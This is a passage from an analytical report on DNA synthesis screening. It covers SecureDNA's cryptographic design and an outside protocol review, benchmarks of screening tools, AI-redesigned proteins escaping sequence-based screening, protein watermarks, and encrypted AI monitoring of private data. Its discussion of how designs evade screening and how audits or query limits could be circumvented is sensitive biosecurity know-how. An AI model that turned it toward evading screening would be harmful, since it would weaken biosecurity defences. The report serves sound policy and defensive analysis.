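| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Common Mechanism, SeqScreen | Benchtop synthesizer that sends each sequence to its manufacturer or a cloud service | SecureDNA |
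| Who can read a harmless order | The provider | The machine's owner and the service | The provider |
| What outsiders learn | Nothing | The sequence, and possibly the customer's identity | The provider's account, the time, the approximate length and any matches |
| Who holds the hazard list | Every provider | The service | The service |
| Who reviews a flag | The provider | The manufacturer, the service or both | The provider |
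| Where readable orders may be stored | With the provider | With the owner and the service | With the provider |

For the customer, local software is slightly more private than SecureDNA, because no information about the order leaves the provider.

The drawback is that many people then have the hazard list or the criteria for a match. IBBIS publishes both. A commercial vendor could instead supply its list scrambled, but a provider with a local copy could still test unlimited sequences without anyone outside noticing. SecureDNA's limits on queries work only because the queries go through someone else's computers.

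Wheeler and colleagues, who developed the Common Mechanism, acknowledge that openness could help someone design a sequence to evade it. But they argue that the software recognises a wide range of variants, that outsiders can find and fix its faults, and that free, open software will bring in providers who would otherwise not screen. They also limit the list to well-established hazards from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. They say these are only a fraction of the sequences that could be misused.

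### How much of the market screens

Berman puts the consortium's membership at 36 companies with about 80% of the global market, as of April 2026. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (February 2026) claims only that members represent the majority of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The 80% figure may date from 2009, when the trade magazine GEN reported that the five founding companies made 80% of all synthesized genes. Membership has since grown sevenfold in a much larger market, so the share could be the same by coincidence, but people may have just kept repeating the old number.

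Membership also doesn't prove that a company screens every order. Berman cites tests in which researchers posed as customers and found that some members didn't screen consistently. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones still did so inconsistently.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), an update from the funder Sentinel Bio, still listed screening by more than 80% of companies as a goal for 2030. Berman's 80% is a share of the market rather than of companies, so comparing the two figures can't show how close the industry is to the goal.

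Some of this vagueness is deliberate. IFP opposes publishing lists of providers that screen, because an attacker could also use them to see which companies to avoid. In its model of a determined attacker, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of providers barely reduces the risk, but protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60%. This result holds only if the screening is effective and the attacker can't tell which providers screen.

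No one appears to have published figures for how much DNA each tool screens, so it is impossible to say what share of the world's orders an outside screening company can read.

### What the benchmarks and the standard test

NIST's comparison used 999 pieces of DNA, about half from dangerous genes of regulated pathogens and half from harmless organisms. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous pieces and classified at least 97% of all pieces correctly. The false-alarm rate ranged from zero to 3.3%, and just over half the false alarms involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives. Laird and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different definitions of a dangerous sequence. Laird's co-authors include developers of the tools, who also helped choose the pass mark.

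To pass, a tool must catch 95% of dangerous pieces and classify 75% of all pieces correctly, so the mark is stricter about missed hazards than about false alarms. In a test with 200 dangerous and 200 harmless pieces, a tool that caught every dangerous piece could flag half of the harmless ones and still pass. This makes sense for what Laird and colleagues call a "minimum acceptable level of performance", since missing a real hazard is worse than wasting a review.

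The benchmark doesn't test privacy, so a tool could get full marks even if it made every order public. NIST scored SecureDNA, which sent scrambled queries to a remote database, on the same scale as SeqScreen, which ran on NIST's own machines. All six tools met the baseline for accuracy, which shows that SecureDNA's secrecy doesn't prevent it from doing so.

ISO 20688-2 sets out procedures for DNA providers, and RAND describes it as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. Much of it concerns the quality of the DNA, such as its purity. The screening clause, which Berman reproduces, recommends that every producer use a screening system, its own or a third party's. After a match, the producer can investigate further or reject the order. If it chooses to make DNA from a regulated pathogen or toxin, it must get a written description of the intended use from the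 customer.

The ISO clause doesn't restrict who may read an order during screening, and it accepts in-house and outside systems equally. It recommends keeping the customer's details, the sequence and the intended use for at least eight years, but only for orders involving regulated pathogens or toxins. In 2009 the consortium promised to keep records of every order. A provider that followed the ISO recommendation and deleted its other records sooner would protect harmless customers' privacy better than one that kept the consortium's promise.

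ASPR suggests that providers consider periodic penetration testing, partly to check that customer data is secure. In these tests, hired specialists try to break into a system. Such testing is the closest thing to a privacy test in official advice, but it could show only whether a thief can get at the orders, not whether the screening company should have been able to read them.

### What cryptography adds

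Providers' existing contracts are the first argument against elaborate cryptography. Wheeler and colleagues report that providers generally promise not to share a customer's identity or sequences with third parties, and that some consider this promise critical to their business. Contractual penalties only apply after a leak, but a provider that uses local software can keep its promise because it sends nothing to outsiders.

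IFP calls sequence screening "the easy part" and wants wider coverage before more technical research. An attacker doesn't need to defeat a sophisticated screening system while other companies sell gene-length DNA without screening. On this view, the best tool is the one that reluctant providers will install.

These arguments are convincing for an established provider that checks orders against government control lists, because the customer already trusts the provider with the sequence and the list is mostly public. The arguments are weaker for newly discovered hazards. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may leave many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. A patch to a public list shows everyone what the previous version missed, and providers that are slow to install it remain exposed. SecureDNA can add a hazard to its central database without announcing it,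 and every provider that uses the system then screens for it.

But a secret list is harder for outsiders to check. Wheeler and colleagues published their list partly so that governments and companies could make sure it wouldn't flag sequences for unexpected reasons. SecureDNA's users can't inspect its list in the same way, so they have to trust the people who maintain it.

Cryptography could help most with benchtop synthesizers. Local software would put a copy of the hazard list, or at least the means to test sequences against it, in a machine the customer owns. A remote service that reads each sequence would remove the secrecy that some customers buy these machines for. An oblivious system avoids both problems, provided the owner can't bypass it. IFP believes modern cryptography could allow screening even on machines with no network connection. As of November 2026, Monrad and colleagues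 knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

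## What weaknesses have been found in the cryptographic systems?

Sherman and colleagues presented the most detailed outside review of a cryptographic screening system, a study of SecureDNA, in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. They concluded that orders stay secret, but found two weaknesses in the protocols around the keyed hash and rated both as low risk. Five of the six authors are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one of those five also works at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

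They knew of no earlier study of the design, engineering and implementation of any DNA screening system, so the lack of published flaws in the other tools is weak evidence that those tools are secure.

### What the reviewers examined

The published descriptions did not explain the system's protocols in enough detail, so the reviewers reconstructed them from about 64,000 lines of source code and from network traffic on their own working copy. They then looked at four goals: the hazard list stays secret, orders stay secret, providers get correct answers, and exemption tokens work only for people entitled to use them.

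The reviewers did not examine the biology behind the hazard list or the mathematics of the keyed hash, and they did not check the code for low-level programming mistakes. They also did not see the software the SecureDNA team uses to watch for abuse, which isn't public.

Their main method was formal protocol analysis. The analyst writes down each participant's role as a sequence of messages sent and received. Encryption, signatures and hashes become symbols that nobody can undo without the right key. The analyst assumes an attacker who controls the whole network and can take part in any number of sessions. A program then searches for a run of the protocol that violates a stated goal. One such run shows that the protocol fails to meet the goal, and a complete search that finds none proves that the protocol meets it in that model.

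For example, mutual authentication requires that if a provider finishes the opening exchange believing it has reached a certain keyserver, that keyserver took part in the same exchange, with the same random values. The same must hold with the roles reversed.

People often miss failures of this kind when they check a protocol by eye. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published an authentication protocol in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a flaw in it 17 years later using an analysis tool. Sherman and colleagues used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which the research organisation MITRE developed with NSA funding. Such tools can find logical flaws in a protocol, but not programming mistakes or weaknesses in the encryption itself.

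### Two failed properties

The opening exchange in version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA was supposed to let a provider and a server confirm each other's identity. The analysis proved that the provider could confirm it had reached a genuine server, but also that the server could not confirm who was contacting it.

This weakened the query limits that protect the hazard list, because a server can't reliably apply a limit if it can't verify whose queries it is counting. The weakness did not affect the secrecy of orders.

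The reviewers built a working demonstration but still rated the risk as low. The weakness mattered only if a provider was dealing with a malicious or compromised server. Monitoring would also probably detect the extra queries eventually, and the reviewers thought an attacker would gain little from learning the list.

The SecureDNA team replied that it didn't need to know who had sent a query, because it associates queries with the digital credentials sent with them. It still adopted the reviewers' correction in version 1.1.0. Each side now signs a fuller record of the exchange that includes both sides' credentials. The change took about five lines of code, and the reviewers found, using their program, that both properties hold in the corrected version.

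The reviewers would have preferred mutual TLS, a standard way for two computers to identify each other. The team had avoided it partly because the usual certificate format is complex, and partly because that format doesn't let several parties share control of the root certificate, which gives all the others their authority. Shared control makes sense for a system meant to have no single point of failure. But in the version reviewed, the SecureDNA Foundation was still the only root of trust, so the team had taken on the risk of designing its own protocol without yet gaining shared control.

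The second failed property concerned the database's answers, which had no firm cryptographic tie to the requests that prompted them. The provider relied on TLS to match each answer to its request. A mismatch could lead a provider to make a hazardous sequence or refuse a harmless one. No one could exploit this in the software as deployed. The reviewers called it a latent vulnerability, meaning that a later change to the software could expose it, and judged that the overall risk might be relatively low.

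Version 1.1.0 also helps with this problem. In the reviewers' model, correcting the opening exchange was enough for the basic ordering protocol to pass this test, but their published table has no equivalent result for exemption tokens. The reviewers had not studied the signed receipts, which providers can leave off, but thought the receipts could also solve the problem, if somewhat inefficiently.

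### Why the proofs did not prevent this

Neither weakness was in the keyed hash. Its mathematical proof covers how the keyservers compute the hash when some of them are dishonest, but not how computers identify one another or how servers count queries.

Computer-checked proofs have a similar limitation, because a correct proof of the wrong statement gives no protection. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that these proofs are highly sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that human experts often have to check the formulation.

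The designers claimed more for the query limits than they had proved. In 2024, Baum and colleagues wrote that the limits made it "impossible" to recover the list by testing guesses. The journal version of their paper, from February 2026, says the limits thwart such attempts. It doesn't cite the outside review, although the reviewers had met the designers in June and July 2025.

The journal version reports progress on key rotation, which version 1.0.8 lacked. The production system now completes a rotation every one to two weeks. It has five keyservers, any three of which can answer a query. In an emergency, the team can rebuild the entire hashed list in three days, but this would not stop a thief who had both the old key and a copy of the old list from testing guesses against that copy.

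SecureDNA's security depends partly on people it doesn't control. For example, its software encrypts the secret keys that providers store, but this helps little if a provider stores the passphrase carelessly. The team recommends better methods, including secure hardware where suitable, but can't make providers use them.

Proofs of secrecy also can't show that a match is correct. Baum and colleagues reported no random false alarms in 2024, but the 2026 version of their paper reports 30, or about one in 5,000 sequences, so the earlier figure is no longer reliable. All 30 came from virus strains or deliberately created mutants that were missing from GenBank, the public database that SecureDNA uses to recognise harmless DNA. The difference may be partly due to definitions, since the 2024 paper did not count matches to close relatives of a hazard as false alarms. The 2026 version also reports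 lower overall rates than the 2024 paper, with the system flagging 0.57% of sequences and recommending refusal for 0.27%.

### The system's own watcher

The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that the system's main defence against attempts to extract the hazard list is auditing. Software raises an alert when an account behaves unusually. The system or its staff can then revoke that account's credentials or a whole chain of certificates, which would cut off everyone who depends on the chain.

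A caption in the 2024 paper's supplementary material describes recording the number of matches associated with each certificate and looking for patterns that suggest an attack, so the reviewers slightly overstated their criticism when they wrote that the paper doesn't mention this strategy. But the paper doesn't fully describe the auditing, and the auditing code is private.

The system therefore depends on monitoring its own users, although it was built to limit surveillance. The auditors can't read harmless orders, but they can see the activity of each provider's account. This reveals little about any one customer of a large provider, because the account combines the orders of thousands of customers.

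Benchtop synthesizers would make the same records more revealing. In the 2024 design, each machine sends its own certificate with every screening request. If one laboratory owns the machine, the records would show when that laboratory makes DNA and roughly how much, even if every sequence stays secret. A competitor could infer from an unusual burst of activity that a project had reached an important stage.

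There are good reasons for some kind of auditing. A fixed limit that accommodates a busy provider may also accommodate a patient thief, but someone reviewing several weeks of activity might tell them apart. Publishing the exact alert thresholds would also help people stay below them.

The reviewers accept that monitoring has a role but don't want it to be the first line of defence, because a stronger protocol keeps working even when nobody is paying attention. Monitoring is expensive and hard to sustain, and nobody can guarantee that future staff will follow the procedures as carefully as today's. The monitoring software could also contain errors, and it has to allow for large differences between providers.

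Someone has to watch the auditors, which is a modest form of the recursive oversight problem that Trask and colleagues described. A dishonest auditor could profile a provider's activity or wrongly shut it out, but could not read its harmless orders without also getting the use of enough keyservers. The secrecy of the hazard list depends much more on the auditors doing their job. An outside specialist could inspect the auditors' software under a confidentiality agreement, so that others could rely on it without the alert criteria becoming public. Sherman and colleagues list a review of the auditing as an open problem.

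In their conference talk, the researchers called SecureDNA "the most promising screening system" but said it "depends critically on auditing". They did not conclude that providers should avoid the system.

### Flaws in secure enclaves

Secure enclaves, which some designers want to use for running AI models on private data, have had more serious failures. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeated enclave protections on Intel or AMD processors. Someone with physical access to a machine could use them to obtain protected data or make a compromised machine appear genuine to remote users. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks, which leaves the owner of the building responsible for preventing them. In January 2026, researchers disclosed a separate flaw, StackWarp, that let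 a machine's operator interfere with protected computations on AMD processors, and AMD issued updates to fix it. The physical attacks matter more for private monitoring because the organisation that owns the computers may be the one the enclave is supposed to keep out.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Sherman and colleagues assumed that the underlying cryptography was sound. On 5 December 2026, two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic. Both companies made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, correcting one particular program would not remove them. The companies reported that the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and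 aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect SecureDNA or any other screening system.

Specialists have looked for clues in an advisory that the NSA issued three days earlier. It urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and, as quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from its wording that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, including Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the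 NSA had already specified the larger alternatives in earlier guidance and would probably have listed them again with or without a new attack. Hurst's objection is a good one, and the public wording doesn't show whether the 256-bit curves are weaker than experts had thought.

SecureDNA's keyed hash uses an elliptic curve, and in 2024 Baum and colleagues gave Curve25519 as an example of a suitable one. If SecureDNA's curve turned out to be weak, the blinded numbers that keyservers receive would still reveal nothing about an order. But the secret key that protects both the hazard list and the hashed queries reaching the database might no longer be safe. SecureDNA's TLS connections, which provide a second layer of protection, also use elliptic curves and could fail too.

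Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. SecureDNA can already change its key quickly, but a new key would not fix a flaw in the function's mathematics. The team would have to find a different oblivious function, rebuild the list with it and update the software at every provider to fix such a flaw.

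SecureDNA doesn't appear to have published a plan for this. Its only statement on the subject seems to be one its team made to Sherman and colleagues before the December announcement. The team repeated its doubts about a practical replacement for the keyed hash and said that an attacker with a quantum computer could also break TLS. That is a weak reason to wait, because TLS connections can already use a post-quantum method to agree on keys, and Valsorda urges everyone to adopt it. SecureDNA could upgrade its connections first, while the search for a practical replacement continues.

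## Can screening recognise dangerous sequences designed by AI?

Even perfect cryptography can't help a screening system flag a dangerous sequence that it doesn't recognise. AI design software adds to this risk because it can change much of a protein's sequence while possibly preserving its function. In computer tests, updated screening tools catch most redesigned versions of known hazards. But no tool in use can reliably recognise a dangerous protein that resembles nothing on its hazard list.

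### Why screening looks for resemblance

A gene specifies a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. Each group of three bases in the gene specifies one of twenty common amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do.

Predicting what an unfamiliar protein will do is hard, so sequence screening relies on resemblance to known dangerous sequences. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, because several groups of three bases can specify the same amino acid. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 review, explains that screening software can deal with this by also translating the ordered DNA into amino acids and comparing the proteins.

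Sequence similarity is a good guide to what natural DNA encodes, because related proteins descend from a common ancestor and usually keep part of its sequence. But a protein can keep its function even when much of its sequence changes. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, and haemoglobin, which carries it in blood, have similar folds although most of their amino acids differ. That difference took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, but design software can propose a new sequence for a given shape far more quickly. It can also design proteins from scratch, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) warns that current screening software often misses these.

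### The Microsoft-led studies

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) is the main test of this weakness. It reported that existing tools could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Its twelve authors included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and people from two DNA synthesis providers, several developers of screening tools, and IBBIS, which runs the Common Mechanism.

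Working only on computers, the team produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed thousands of the redesigned ones. The developers then updated their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by the same team, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the updates.

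That average covers only the designs that computer estimates rated as more likely to keep their function. Leaving out designs that wouldn't work is reasonable, but the figure's accuracy depends on those estimates. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but pointed out that turning an AI-generated sequence into enough of a working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs might be impractical to make.

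*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The results suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and differ enough from the originals to get past updated screening. This is reassuring about the design tools of 2025, but less so about later ones, which may be more capable.

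In July 2026, the original twelve authors and one new colleague published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether four updated tools could still recognise redesigned genes from short pieces. Like the earlier study, this one was done entirely on computers. The team used about 700,000 pieces from 5,505 sequences of concern and about 170,000 from harmless ones. Two of the four tools were robust without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two performed better than before.

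The authors scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of both missed hazards and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of dangerous items flagged and FN the number missed. TN is the number of harmless items passed and FP the number flagged. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. In an invented test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless items, a tool that got 90 of each right would score 0.8. A tool that caught every dangerous item but flagged half of the harmless ones would score only 0.58, although it would pass NIST's test.

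The follow-up used redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already recognised when whole. The results therefore show how well the tools detect pieces of recognisable designs, but they don't cover most of the designs that had originally escaped detection.

The paper omits the detailed data as a potential information hazard (information that could help someone do harm), but researchers can ask IBBIS for access. It also numbers the tools instead of naming them, which avoids revealing which ones are weaker but prevents providers from using the results to choose between products. No one from SecureDNA co-wrote either study, so the results are weak evidence about its rather different method.

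### The limits of exact matching

SecureDNA compares keyed hashes, so it can detect only exact matches between pieces of DNA. To compensate, it predicts which altered versions of a hazard would still work and adds them to its database. It can then recognise many sequences that nobody has ever made, but only if they were among those predictions.

No list of predictions can be complete. A chain of 75 amino acids, which is short for a protein, has 20^75 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^97. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fewer than one in 10^11 sequences may perform even a simple binding function. If the share were one in 10^11, about 4 × 10^86 sequences would still work, too many for any database to hold. SecureDNA's task is easier because it looks for short pieces, and one match is enough to flag an order. But a new design may share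 no piece with any known hazard.

Baum and colleagues, who designed SecureDNA, expect advances in protein design to make their method gradually less effective. The other tools have a similar problem, since Wittmann and colleagues found that detection fell as the redesigned pieces became less like the originals. They conclude that existing tools would become ineffective if design software could produce working proteins with minimal similarity to natural ones. In their view, current software appears largely unable to do this, so existing tools remain useful for now.

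### Predicting what a sequence does

Abel and colleagues want screening to predict what a protein could do, so that it can flag dangerous proteins whatever their sequence. The 21 co-authors include people from NIST, SecureDNA and several developers of screening tools. They argue that the rarity of working proteins is an advantage, because all working proteins have to obey the same physical and chemical rules, which leave patterns in their sequences. AI models can learn these patterns from known proteins and may be able to recognise them in designs that have never existed in nature.

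A screening tool also only has to rule out particular harmful functions, not work out everything a protein does. Abel and colleagues propose starting with small AI classifiers, each trained to recognise a single function, such as the action of one family of toxins. Each classifier would sort sequences into those that almost certainly lack the function, those that probably have it, and those for which the evidence is too weak to tell. A person would review the last two groups. Toxins would come first, because scientists understand fairly well how a toxin's structure produces its effect.

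This approach could also reduce false alarms. Current tools sometimes flag a harmless gene because it comes from a regulated organism, whereas a tool that assessed function could let that gene through. Fewer innocent customers would then have to explain their research to a reviewer.

The opposing argument is that nobody can reliably predict harm from a sequence alone. A viral protein may be harmless by itself and dangerous only as part of a complete virus. A protein that damages one kind of cell may have no effect on another. Abel and colleagues accept that context matters and would postpone work on the more complicated ways microbes cause disease. They also acknowledge that most available laboratory data comes from natural proteins and close variants, so a model may fail on the unfamiliar designs it is meant to assess.

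Short pieces of DNA are even harder to screen. Software can predict the shape of a long designed protein and compare it with the shapes of known hazards, but this doesn't work for a short piece in isolation. Wittmann and colleagues say it is unknown whether anyone can predict a dangerous function from such a piece if the design differs greatly from anything natural. They think a reliable judgement would probably require other evidence, such as the rest of the order, other orders and information about the customer.

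False positives also accumulate as the number of classifiers grows. If each of 100 classifiers wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sequences, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 9.5%. By comparison, SecureDNA flagged less than 1% of the sequences in its own test. Abel and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that later systems combine several predicted properties into one judgement.

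Eight people signed both the proposal and the 2026 follow-up, and both groups agree that screening needs to move towards function, though how far it can get is still uncertain. There is a fairly strong case for classifiers that recognise redesigned versions of well-studied toxins, but a much weaker one for a general detector of dangerous biology. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues wrote that no function-predicting system was ready for operational use. For now, it makes more sense for providers to add function prediction to resemblance-based screening than to give up a tested method for an untested one.

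### The cost to privacy

Exact matching only checks whether each piece of DNA equals an entry on the list. A keyed hash allows this check with little computation while hiding everything else about the piece. To assess function, a model needs information about how the parts of a sequence relate to each other, including distant parts that come together when the protein folds, and the hash destroys this information. Secure computation could in principle run the model on an order without letting anyone else read it, but this would take far more computation.

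A provider could avoid showing orders to an outside service by running the model on its own computers, since it has to read the orders anyway. But anyone with a copy of the model could test it without limit, as with a local hazard list, and might also learn something about the sensitive data used to train it. Abel and colleagues would therefore give copies only to trusted providers and tool developers, and have everyone else send orders to an online service. Without secure computation, that service would have to read the orders, so an order's privacy would depend on whether its provider had qualified for a copy. Abel and colleagues also suggest retraining the models often, to make it harder to learn from repeated tests what a model lets through.

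A screening system could instead look closely at only a minority of orders. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, predicts that screening will need several tools arranged in a cascade. An oblivious matching system could check every order first, and software could clear DNA that closely matches known harmless genes. Only unfamiliar sequences would then go to a model that reads them in full. This would protect the graduate student's fluorescent protein gene but not a company's AI-designed drug candidate, which is unfamiliar for legitimate reasons and is probably the sequence the company most wants to keep secret.

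### Watermarks for AI-designed proteins

Google DeepMind has proposed giving providers evidence of where an unfamiliar design came from. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 30 September 2026) introduced a family of watermarking methods for synthetic biology. They adjust certain amino acids in a design to create a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect with the right key. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, a provider could use the key to confirm that the pattern is present and agrees with what the customer has said. If the pattern came from a design tool with safeguards against misuse, the provider would have some reason to think the sequence was safe.

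DeepMind tested whether its SynthID Bio watermark impairs binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a particular target. *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that watermarked designs for three targets succeeded as often as unmarked ones and bound as strongly. In early tests, a watermarked virus that infects bacteria also still worked. A separate version of SynthID Bio marks the three-dimensional structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, but the sequence version matters more for screening because DNA orders contain sequences, not structure files.

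These tests show that the watermark does little harm to the proteins, but they don't show that it can withstand an attack. DeepMind lists resistance to deliberate tampering as an unsolved problem. Experts quoted in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* warned that the AI technologies that add watermarks can also remove them.

The harm from removing a watermark depends on the watermark's purpose. DeepMind also hopes to help public databases identify artificial entries, and removing the mark could defeat that purpose. In DNA screening, the mark is a sign of trust, so removing it would only make an order look less trustworthy. A forged mark would be more serious, as would a genuine mark on a dangerous design that got past the tool's safeguards, because either could lead a provider to skip a review.

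The larger weakness is that SynthID Bio depends on the cooperation of design tool developers. NTI reports that openly available protein design tools have almost no safeguards, and developers who have added none are unlikely to add a watermark voluntarily. Natural genes and designs from older software also have no mark. Until most legitimate designers use watermarked tools, providers will learn very little from a missing mark and will still have to examine unmarked orders by other means.

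*MARCO* (2026) describes a watermark for protein structures that carries over to other models trained on marked designs, even if their developers don't cooperate. This could help investigators trace a design to its source. The watermark could be misleading as a sign of safety, because a copied model might reproduce it without any of the original model's safeguards.

Checking a watermark could intrude less on ordinary customers than having an outside service judge what their protein does. A provider that held the watermark key could run the check on its own computers and would learn little more than which design tool the customer had used. But this key raises the same problem as the key to a hashed hazard list. If every provider held it, a leak might help someone forge the mark. If only a central body held it, that body would have to read the orders or run the check on data it could not read.

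## Can an AI search private data and report only biological threats?

A model that predicts what a protein does, or works out what a person is planning, needs far more information than a keyed hash reveals. Eric Drexler has proposed letting AI read private data in full while strictly limiting what it can output. Engineers could build a rough version now, using secure enclaves. Technical controls can enforce the output limits, but they can't make the AI's judgements accurate. Because real threats are so rare, even a small error rate would expose many innocent people.

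### Garfinkel's forecast

Garfinkel (2017), in *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences*, described how a government might search private data without reading it. The scheme came from an essay by Andrew Trask, who later co-wrote the framework of structured transparency. It has five steps:

1. An agency trains a classifier to recognise signs of a certain crime and sets the score at which it flags someone.
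2. An independent auditor confirms that the classifier does what the agency says it does.
3. The agency encrypts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and gives this version to companies that hold user data, such as messaging services.
4. Each company runs the encrypted classifier on its own users' data. The results come out encrypted, so the company can't read them.
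5. The company sends the results to the agency, which decrypts them and gets a list of suspicious people to investigate further.

The agency never sees the data of people who aren't on the list, and the company doesn't learn the criteria or who is on the list. The encryption hides the classifier but not the users' data, which the company must be able to read. The scheme therefore doesn't work for services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message.

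Garfinkel had several doubts about the scheme. Homomorphic encryption was far too slow for complex classifiers. An agency might not be able to get training data without invading people's privacy first. The public would have to trust the auditor to be independent and to notice if the agency lied. For crimes with very few true cases, such as terrorism, it might be impossible to build a classifier that was accurate enough, or to show that it was. Researchers have made homomorphic encryption much faster since 2017, but the other doubts remain.

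### Drexler's design

Drexler's proposal, in *Security without Dystopia*, is more ambitious. Garfinkel's classifier looks for one kind of crime in one company's data, while Drexler's AI can combine many sources and follow whatever clues it finds. The design is meant to detect plans for hijackings, bombings or bioterrorism while ruling out mass surveillance:

1. AI systems inside a sealed boundary read rich sources of information.
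2. They can follow any clue, but can report only identifiers of specific threats.
3. Human investigators, who work outside the boundary, can ask only permitted questions about a particular case.
4. The system limits how many questions they can ask and how broad the questions can be.
5. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks broader information, which Drexler compares to issuing a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence.
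6. The system delivers the relevant information to the people who decide whether to act.

Drexler also suggests time windows, which could give investigators recent data while keeping older records sealed. Sensitive actions could require several people to use their keys, and overseers could withdraw permissions after abuse. The proposal is a sketch that doesn't specify how to build the boundary. Drexler names complexity, reliability and trust as challenges that grow with the system's size.

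The limit on what a report can reveal is fairly easy to make precise. If the AI can only fill in a form that identifies one of 10 million records and one of 16 types of threat, there are 160 million possible reports, so each report carries about 27 bits of information. That is enough to identify a person but not to pass on their medical history. A free-text report could contain almost anything the AI had read.

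Limiting the number of questions protects the population better than it protects any one person. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 24 well-chosen questions are enough to single out one person among 10 million, because 2^24 is about 16.8 million. An investigator limited to 100 questions could still learn a good deal about a former spouse, even though 100 questions are too few to read everybody's files. The system also has to control which questions investigators ask, so someone has to judge whether each question concerns the case.

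### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run an AI on data without ever holding that data in readable form. As a simple analogy, a person might want a stranger to add 5 to a private number, 3. The person adds a secret 40 and hands over 43. The stranger returns 48, and the person subtracts 40 to get 8. Real schemes also allow multiplication, and a language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications. Programmers replace the model's other functions with approximations that use only these two operations. Each multiplication reduces how much more computing can be done on the encrypted data, and a slow step called bootstrapping restores that capacity.

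The latest tests use Llama-3-8B, a freely available language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, which is much less capable than the leading models of 2026. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports processing an encrypted input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 100 English words, in 85.3 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) and 21.6 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for the same length of text on one GPU, but its complete system is published so that others can check and improve it.

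These times cover only reading. Writing is much slower because the model produces its answer one token at a time. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding et al., 2026) estimates that each token takes 5.2 to 6.8 minutes on one GPU, depending on how much text comes before it. At the faster rate, a 50-token report would take more than four hours. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) had earlier reported less than 100 seconds per token, but in *ROSETTA*'s reimplementation of that method, each token took more than eight minutes on the same type of GPU, even though the two papers share three authors. Both papers added up the timings of separate parts instead of timing a complete run, so the true speed is uncertain.

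This is still great progress. In 2021, Garfinkel estimated the overhead of computing on fully encrypted data at very roughly a factor of a billion. By a rough calculation, a GPU working on unprotected data could process 128 tokens in one or two hundredths of a second, so the overhead in You and colleagues' test was a factor of several thousand.

A monitoring system could avoid slow text generation by asking the model only for a yes or no. Even so, at 85.3 seconds each, 10 million checks would keep almost 10,000 GPUs busy for a day, and each check would cover only about 100 words. If a cascade like the one proposed for DNA screening sent only 1% of the items to the encrypted model, about 100 GPUs could check them in a day. This might suit a model that examines unfamiliar DNA designs, provided the model was no larger and the designs no longer than in the test. It wouldn't suit Drexler's AI,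 which has to compare many documents and reason about what it finds.

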